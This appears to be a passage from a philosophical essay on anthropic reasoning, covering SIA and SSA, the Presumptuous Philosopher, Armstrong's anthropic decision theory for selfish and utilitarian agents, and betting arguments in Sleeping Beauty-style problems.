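The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes, without doing any experiments, that the first theory is a trillion times as likely as the second. Experiments can hardly change the philosopher's mind, because the chance that the experimenters cheated or made a mistake is much greater than one in a trillion.

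In a medium-sized universe, FNC and narrow SSA share this problem because they give the same answer as SIA. Only SSA with a broad reference class avoids it. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is still the better theory and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. Neal accepts it when the theories being compared differ about how densely life fills a universe of a given size, but draws no conclusion when they differ about the size itself.

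Armstrong blames the prior. SIA favors worlds in which *you* are likely to exist, and these need not be crowded. This is why our existence favored the theory of life on Earth alone by 4:1 over the theory that gave every planet the same chance. He gives three priors for a galaxy of a trillion planets:

- **All or one.** Either every planet has life or only one does, with equal probability. Finding yourself on a particular planet favors "every planet" by a trillion to one, and the expected number of inhabited planets doubles, from half a trillion to a trillion.
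- **Independent planets.** Each planet has life with probability 1/2, whatever happens elsewhere. Your existence shows that your own planet has life and nothing about the others, so the expected number rises by half a planet.
- **Common or specialized.** One theory predicts a hundred billion inhabited planets spread evenly through the galaxy. The other predicts only a million, but makes life very likely on planets with oxygen and water, like ours. Your existence favors the second theory, and the expected number falls from about fifty billion to about ten billion.

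In the first case, "only one planet has life" combines a trillion hypotheses, one for each planet, which share a probability of 1/2. "Every planet has life" is a single hypothesis with a probability of 1/2. Although the prior looks neutral, it gives the hypothesis that only your planet has life a trillionth of the weight it gives "every planet has life".

An example from Brewer and colleagues shows that a prior that looks cautious can strongly affect the conclusion. They spread their uncertainty about how often life arises on suitable planets evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under FNC, someone who knows only that they exist becomes 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand per planet. Brewer and colleagues see this as a reason to reject FNC. With their selection factor, existence is evidence only against chances so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. Armstrong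 could answer that their prior, like his first one, makes the chance of life high on all the planets or low on all of them.

Armstrong's diagnosis explains where the trillion comes from, but the problem remains. The same chemistry operates on every planet, so it is often reasonable to treat life on one as correlated with life on the others, and two theories that do this with equal priors still produce the philosopher's update. Armstrong adds that ordinary observations should outweigh this update, since even a factor of a trillion trillion trillion is only about 120 bits, less information than a paragraph of text. But an observation helps only if it is more likely under one theory than the other, and most of what we see is equally likely whether or not distant planets have life.

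His better defense is that SIA is equivalent to ordinary updating. If astronomers chose one planet in advance and found life on it, they would rightly favor "every planet" over "only one" by a trillion to one. Someone who rejects the philosopher's conclusion has to explain why our planet is different. The usual explanation is that nobody chose Earth in advance, and that whichever planet had life would have seemed special to its inhabitants. This is the idea behind broad SSA, so the Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument depend on the same disagreement.

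### Very large universes

The commenter who raised forgetting also objected that SSA applies to the whole universe, not just the part we can see. The commenter argued that if we cannot handle an infinite universe, we should approximate it with one large enough to contain copies. Armstrong replied that the correct way to handle SSA is to address its exact question, but that his approximation is good enough for most purposes.

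FNC has particular trouble in a vast universe. If every possible set of memories almost certainly occurs somewhere, the fact that someone has yours is no evidence for anything. Imagine a universe of a million boxes, each with a 1% chance of containing an observer. Under one theory all the boxes are red, and under another only a thousand are red and the rest are blue. You see red. Under both theories someone almost certainly sees red, so FNC leaves the odds unchanged if the observers are otherwise identical. If you treat yourself as a random observer, the odds shift by a factor of 1,000 towards the first theory. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki once defended leaving the odds unchanged in a similar model. If we applied that reasoning generally, we could learn little about a sufficiently large universe from any experiment.

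Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) defend the second answer in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*. Their reference class is as narrow as Armstrong's and contains only observers who believe exactly the same things about themselves and their surroundings at a given moment. They choose it partly to avoid deciding whether Neanderthals count. Within a theory, they weight each possible universe by its probability times the number of matching observers.

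In their example, a theory allows two universes. The first has probability 1/3 and contains one person in your state, who is about to have a heart attack. The second has probability 2/3 and contains two such people, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. The weights are 1/3 for the person in the first universe and 2/3 for each person in the second, so your chance of a heart attack is (1/3 + 2/3) / (5/3) = 3/5. Narrow SSA would give 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. When there are copies of you, using the same reference class no longer guarantees the same answer.

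Azhar and colleagues support their weighting with another case. Two universes are equally likely, one with a million people in your state and the other with only one. An outsider who has numbered these people tells you that you are number 1. Both universes have a number 1, so you should now think them equally likely. But in the crowded universe you could just as easily have had any other number, so before you heard yours, that universe must have been a million times as likely as the other. This is the thirder's argument about Sleeping Beauty on a larger scale. A halfer would deny that the universes are equally likely once you know your number, just as SSA gives heads a probability of 2/3 after someone learns that they are in room 1.

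Azhar and colleagues deny that this commits them to SIA, whose treatment of the Presumptuous Philosopher they call absurd. They count observers when working out what a single theory predicts, but not when comparing theories. This blocks the philosopher's conclusion, but makes the answer depend on what counts as a single theory. They would not weight two rival theories, each with probability 1/2, by population. But if a physicist combined the two into one theory in which a random event at the beginning of time selects one or the other, the more crowded outcome would get extra weight, even though the observers and the probabilities would be the same.

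Their method covers only universes with a finite volume, and they leave the Doomsday argument for later work. The method supports Armstrong's choice of a narrow class but does not extend his claim that the theories agree.

### Infinite universes and simulations

Armstrong thinks that our universe is probably infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many copies of everyone. In the 2019 post, he defends ignoring them by pointing out that people in most fields ignore the infinity and work on local problems. He later gave a better reason. Some people argue that our existence tells us nothing about how likely life is, because life must arise somewhere in an infinite universe, however unlikely it is. By the same argument, our observations would tell us nothing about gravity, because somewhere in an infinite universe gravity must seem to exist by pure chance, and nobody accepts that conclusion.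 In both cases, we can compare proportions of observers within a very large sphere and check whether they converge as the sphere grows.

SIA in its usual form still fails, because it relies on counting. Suppose that for every whole number n there is a world with probability 1/2^n that contains 2^n copies of you. SIA gives each world a weight of 1, and infinitely many equal weights cannot be scaled to add up to 1. If two worlds each contain infinitely many copies, SIA cannot compare them. Armstrong argues that because SIA fails in infinite worlds, it is a poor reason to believe the universe is infinite. He is responding to some people's argument that SIA proves the universe is infinite, since it always favors more copies.

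His recent replacement, distributional SIA, uses proportions. For each world, one assigns probabilities q to the types of person one might be, then multiplies the world's prior by 1 / Σq². If there are n equally likely types, the factor is n, as in ordinary SIA. Suppose that infinitely many galaxies each contain an incubator with two rooms, and a single fair coin toss determines which rooms are occupied in all of them. On heads, only room 1 has an occupant, so the factor is 1. On tails, both rooms do, so the factor is 1 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 2. The probability of heads is therefore 1/3, although both worlds contain infinitely many people.

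The drawback is that one has to decide what counts as a type, how likely each type is, and when to apply the factor, since applying it before or after an observation can give different results. Armstrong admits that these choices largely determine the answer. His new rule does not imply either a finite or an infinite universe.

Simulations can make the theories disagree even in a finite universe. Armstrong notes that a medium-sized universe has limited room for them, but a few deliberate copies are enough. Simulations also undermine the evidence that the updates depend on. If we might be living in one, we may learn little from stars and planets about the world where the computer is running. The simulation's builders may not have copied their own history faithfully, and even small differences could greatly change how likely their world was to produce people like us.

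## How a selfish person should bet when copies may exist

When copies exist, the rival theories give different probabilities, so Armstrong first tried to avoid using anthropic probabilities. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses the non-anthropic probability of each world, the person's values, and the links between their decision and their copies' decisions.

He had noticed that people can disagree about the probability and still act alike. Suppose that everyone who wakes in the incubator may buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. A follower of SIA who thinks only about her own coupon expects to gain

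(1/3)(−x) + (2/3)(1 − x) = 2/3 − x.

A follower of SSA might reason that on tails her copy will do whatever she does, and count both coupons. She expects

(1/2)(−x) + (1/2) × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

Both buy at any price below £2/3, so nobody could tell from their bets which probability each of them holds.

### Linked decisions

On tails, one person cannot buy the coupon while her copy refuses it, because two identical people facing the same choice decide alike. Armstrong calls a restriction of this kind a *linking*. A linking is self-confirming if the people's belief in it makes it true. "We will decide alike" passes this test. "We will decide differently" fails, since two identical people who believe it will still reason their way to the same choice. An ADT agent accepts self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility using non-anthropic probabilities.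 (People who are not identical might have to bargain over the gains, a problem Armstrong leaves open.)

The price now depends on what the buyer values. Assume that £2 is worth exactly twice as much to her as £1. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's gains, so on tails she counts both coupons. Her expected gain is 1 − 3x/2, and she pays up to £2/3. An average utilitarian divides the total by the number of people. On tails, two gains of 1 − x average out to 1 − x, so she expects

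(1/2)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

and pays up to £1/2. The first bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although they agree about the coin.

In the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty can do these calculations on Sunday and would want her later selves to stick to the result. In the incubator problem, nobody exists before the copies to do the calculations, so Armstrong adds a principle that it makes no difference whether an original person existed first.

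The average utilitarian's limit also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she includes N people outside the experiment, her limit in pounds is 2(N + 1)/(3N + 4), which rises from 50p when N is 0 towards £2/3 as N grows. This equals the probability of tails that SSA gives when its reference class includes the same outsiders. ADT replaces the awkward choice of a reference class with a choice about whose welfare to average.

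### Armstrong's first answer and Wei Dai's question

Selfish copies want different things, unlike copies of total or average utilitarians, so their Sunday self cannot choose on behalf of them all. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, avoided this problem by comparing a selfish person with an average utilitarian. If both buy the coupon, each loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. The selfish person gains 1 − x because she ignores her copy's gain, and the average utilitarian because she averages the two copies' gains. Armstrong proposed an axiom that people facing the same worlds, linked decisions and payoffs should decide alike, so a selfish person should pay up to £1/2, as an average utilitarian would.

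A commenter, Manfred, objected to the axiom with an example that adds a second coin toss, putting the three possible people in separate worlds. One heads world has one occupant and the other is empty, while each of the two tails worlds has one occupant. An average utilitarian would now pay up to £2/3, although Manfred thought nothing relevant to the bet had changed. Armstrong replied that an average utilitarian does care how many people share her world, and he tightened the axiom to require the same number of people in each world. His reply answers the example, but it doesn't show that a selfish person should also care how many people share her world.

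Wei Dai, who had proposed a decision-theoretic approach to anthropics in 2001, asked how much the selfish person should pay for a ticket that pays £1 on *heads* once she learns that she is in room 1. Armstrong's method seemed to give £1/2 again, and Wei Dai argued that someone who paid £1/2 in both cases could be led into a guaranteed loss.

Armstrong's reply was that learning the room number changes a selfish person's goals as well as her information. Before she learns it, she reasons that on tails she has only a half chance of being the one in room 1 who pays. Her expected gain from agreeing to buy the ticket if she turns out to be there is

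(1/2)(1 − x) + (1/2)(−x/2) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

so she would commit to paying up to £2/3. Once she knows that she is in room 1, she no longer cares about the person in room 2, and her expected gain is (1/2)(1 − x) + (1/2)(−x) = 1/2 − x. Her limit is now £1/2.

Armstrong accepted that this lets others exploit her unless she keeps her commitments. For example, she might commit to paying 66p for the ticket, then sell it for 51p after learning that she is in room 1. She would lose 15p whichever way the coin had landed.

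Wei Dai then gave an example without any copies. Someone tosses a coin out of sight of 100 people, tells 99 of them how it landed, and tells the other one the opposite. You hear "heads". Most people would pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if you average only over the people who might be you, those who heard "heads", you would pay only 50 cents. At a price of x dollars, they each gain 1 − x if the coin landed heads, and the one misinformed person loses x if it landed tails. Armstrong answered that averaging over all 100 people gives the right limit of 99 cents. Wei Dai pointed out that averaging over everyone in the room 1 case gives £2/3, so Armstrong seemed to be using different groups in the two cases. Armstrong provisionally answered that anyone who restricts the average must also allow for how much more likely people are to hear "heads" when it is true.

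### Gnomes in the cells

Beluga (2014) argued in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that selfish people should pay two thirds after all. In the argument, each cell of the incubator contains a gnome before the coin is tossed. If a human appears in its cell, the gnome adopts that human's goals and gives advice about the ticket. Each gnome has a half chance of seeing a human on heads, when only one of the two cells is filled, and is certain to see one on tails. A gnome that sees a human should therefore give tails a probability of 2/3 and advise a selfish human to pay up to two thirds of a dollar for a $1 ticket. This is ordinary Bayesian updating and involves no anthropics, because the gnome existed all along.

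The argument needs care, because a gnome can easily give bad advice. If the human is a total utilitarian, the gnome might give tails a probability of 2/3 and also count two tickets on tails:

(1/3)(−x) + (2/3) × 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3.

It would then recommend paying up to 80 cents, above the correct 67. A commenter called lackofcheese traced the mistake to the gnome in the empty cell. That gnome has no human to serve and does not care what happens, whereas a total utilitarian cares about the human in the other cell even in worlds where she does not exist. A human should follow a gnome's advice only if they share the same values in every possible world.

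A selfish human passes this test if she is indifferent to worlds without her. The gnome has a 1/4 chance of an empty cell, a 1/4 chance of a human and heads, and a 1/2 chance of a human and tails. The expected gain is therefore

0.25 × 0 + 0.25(−x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x,

which reaches zero at x = 2/3.

This result depends on the first term being zero. One reply in the thread imagined gnomes that adopt the goals of the nearest human, even one in the other cell. The first term then becomes 0.25(−x), the total falls to 0.5 − x, and the limit is 50 cents. The counterargument was that a selfish human has no interest in that other person, so she should ignore the gnome's advice. Beluga, playing devil's advocate, then wondered whether everyday selfishness leaves open how to value similar people in other possible worlds.

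### Two kinds of selfishness

Armstrong came to the same conclusion. He accepted the new argument and noticed that it worked without the gnomes. Call the two people in the tails world Jack and Roger, and suppose that heads is equally likely to produce either one. If Jack cares only about worlds containing Jack, his expected gain is 0.5 − 0.75x. But Jack and Roger are identical apart from their names, so Jack might see no difference between a heads world in which he exists and one in which an exact copy exists in his place. If so, he counts the loss in both, and his limit falls to one half. Armstrong asked whether we would treat a friend differently on learning that they were a perfect copy and that the original had never existed.

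Armstrong argued that "selfish" describes a person's values only in ordinary worlds, where each person has a single future. Jack's two attitudes agree in all such worlds, so both count as selfish in the everyday sense. They differ only when we extend the idea to worlds with copies, and he thought it pointless to ask which extension is correct.

A reader objected that people who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may disagree about whether the first penguin they see is a bird, yet there can still be a best answer. This is fair, since agreeing on ordinary cases doesn't make every way of extending a definition equally natural. But even if "selfish" had a best definition, someone with the other set of values would still have reason to bet according to those values.

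Armstrong names both attitudes in the 2017 version of his ADT paper. A *physically selfish* agent values only this particular individual and is indifferent to worlds where that individual does not exist. A *psychologically selfish* agent also values an identical person who exists in their place in another possible world. Neither values a second copy in the same world. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. The table shows the value of buying the coupon from Sleeping Beauty's point of view.

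| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

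The physically selfish agent's expected value is exactly half the total utilitarian's, so both will pay up to the same price for the bet. The factor of two matters only for people with mixed motives. Someone who gives equal weight to total and average utilitarianism will pay up to 60p, but if physical selfishness replaces total utilitarianism in that mix, the limit drops to about 57p.

### The 55-cent ticket

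In the comments on Armstrong's reply, lackofcheese objected that the agent who pays one half has inconsistent preferences, because she can refuse a ticket that she would want whether she learned she was Jack or Roger. Suppose someone offers her a ticket for 55 cents before she knows which she is. She refuses, because her limit is 50 cents. If she then learned that she was Jack, the remaining possibilities would be tails, which had probability 1/2, and heads with Jack, which had probability 1/4. The odds of tails would be 2:1, so she would want the ticket. The same reasoning applies if she learned that she was Roger.

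Armstrong first answered that linked decisions remove the paradox. After lackofcheese spelled out the values involved, Armstrong gave a second answer, that these values mix two incompatible attitudes. Before the agent learns her name, she counts the full loss in the heads world, whoever exists there. Afterwards, she excludes the heads world that contains the other person. Armstrong argued that this is not a consistent way to value worlds. lackofcheese pointed out that SSA also excludes worlds in which one does not exist. Armstrong accepted that SSA was incoherent too, since at the time he rejected anthropic probabilities altogether.

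A psychologically selfish agent, as the table defines her, avoids the inconsistency only by relying on Armstrong's first answer. After learning that she is Jack, she still values Roger in the heads world where he exists instead of her. If Roger would make the same choice after learning his own name, buying still loses money in both heads worlds, and her limit stays at 50 cents. If their choices were no longer linked once they learned their names, Jack's choice could not affect what Roger pays. Her limit would then rise to two thirds of a dollar, and lackofcheese's objection would apply to her too.

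### The selfish Presumptuous Philosopher

Armstrong also applies ADT to the Presumptuous Philosopher, who bets heavily on the more crowded universe because SIA favors it. In his simplest version, the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. A total utilitarian accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong finds this reasonable because in the larger universe all the other philosophers make the same bet and win too. He writes that a selfish philosopher collects only one prize in either universe and so bets at even odds.

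By the paper's classification, this is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher. Suppose the smaller universe's one philosopher is equally likely to be any of the trillion trillion people who would exist in the larger one. A physically selfish philosopher then has a one in a trillion trillion chance of existing in the smaller universe, and doesn't care what happens there if he doesn't exist. He accepts the same extreme odds as the total utilitarian, but without any extra winners to justify them. The passage fits Armstrong's 2011 view of selfishness better than his later one. Beluga had already seen that the two-thirds answer leads to these bets and did not think this was a strong objection.

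### Betting without copies

The 2019 post sets copies aside, and the dispute about selfishness then disappears. Suppose that no world contains more than one person with your experiences, and that in worlds without you no identical person takes your place. Let *a* be the non-anthropic probability that the coin landed tails and you exist, and *b* the probability that it landed heads and you exist. Your choice affects nothing in the other worlds. It follows from ADT's definitions that a total utilitarian and both kinds of selfish agent value the coupon at

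a(1 − x) − bx,

and pay up to a/(a + b), which is P(tails | I exist).

The person who emerged from the bunker in 2020 starts with even prior odds that the Cold War was stable, and the chance of survival was 75% if it was and 25% if it wasn't. For a coupon that pays £1 if the Cold War was stable, *a* is 0.375 and *b* is 0.125, so all three agents pay up to 75p, which matches the ordinary update.

Average utilitarians are still an exception, because they divide each gain by the number of people in the world. Armstrong shows how this imitates the Doomsday argument. Event X has probability p and ensures humanity's survival, in which case Ω people will ever live. Otherwise only ω people will. Event Y has the same probability but nothing to do with survival. An average utilitarian may choose a free coupon that pays £1 on X or one that pays £1 on Y. With p = 1/2, ω = 10 and Ω = 1,000, the expected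 values are:

- **Coupon on X:** p/Ω = 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005.
- **Coupon on Y:** p[p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω] = 0.5 × (0.0005 + 0.05) ≈ 0.025.

She values the second coupon about 50 times as much, although both events have the same probability. She would pay only about a penny for the coupon on X. The difference arises because a pound raises the average more when fewer people share it, not because she fears extinction. She gives survival the same even chance as everyone else. Armstrong groups psychologically selfish agents with average utilitarians here, but a selfish agent without copies has no reason to divide by the population and values the two coupons equally.

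### Whether beliefs should depend on values

The average utilitarian's penny is a poor guide to how likely she thinks survival is. Carlsmith argues more generally that what to believe and how to bet are separate questions. A halfer who cares about her copy can refuse an even bet on heads, because on tails they would both lose, and still think that heads and tails are equally likely. Carlsmith compares the distinction to the difference between believing that a dog exists and loving it. He also points out that when people wonder how many copies of them exist, they usually want to know what the world is like, and they often need an answer before they can decide how to bet.

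Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, defends this separation against a well-known betting argument. The argument uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she may take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If she follows SIA and also counts the winnings from both tails awakenings, she expects to gain

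(1/3)(−19) + (2/3)(12) = 5/3 dollars,

so she accepts. On heads she wins 17 and loses 19. On tails she loses 14 and wins 6 twice. Either way she is $2 poorer. Like the gnome that recommended paying 80 cents, she has counted the second awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. ADT avoids this by starting from non-anthropic probabilities.

Many people conclude that Beauty should give up SIA. DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, she would refuse the combination of bets. If she could not, she has good reason to take the second bet on waking, whatever she did earlier. The loss also depends on her caring about her other awakening and treating her choice then as tied to her choice now. If she were selfish, or considered only what her choice causes, the argument would give her no reason to abandon SIA. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject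 where people should adjust their factual beliefs to suit their values in this way.

Armstrong is now close to this position. In his essay with the three roads, he explains that Dutch books do not work in anthropics, because in a world where you do not exist there is no "you" to lose money. In a footnote, he suggests that Dutch books might still settle what probabilities people should have if they care about something besides themselves, since they can lose something even in a world without them. He adds that it would be odd if selfish people had different probabilities just because they were selfish.
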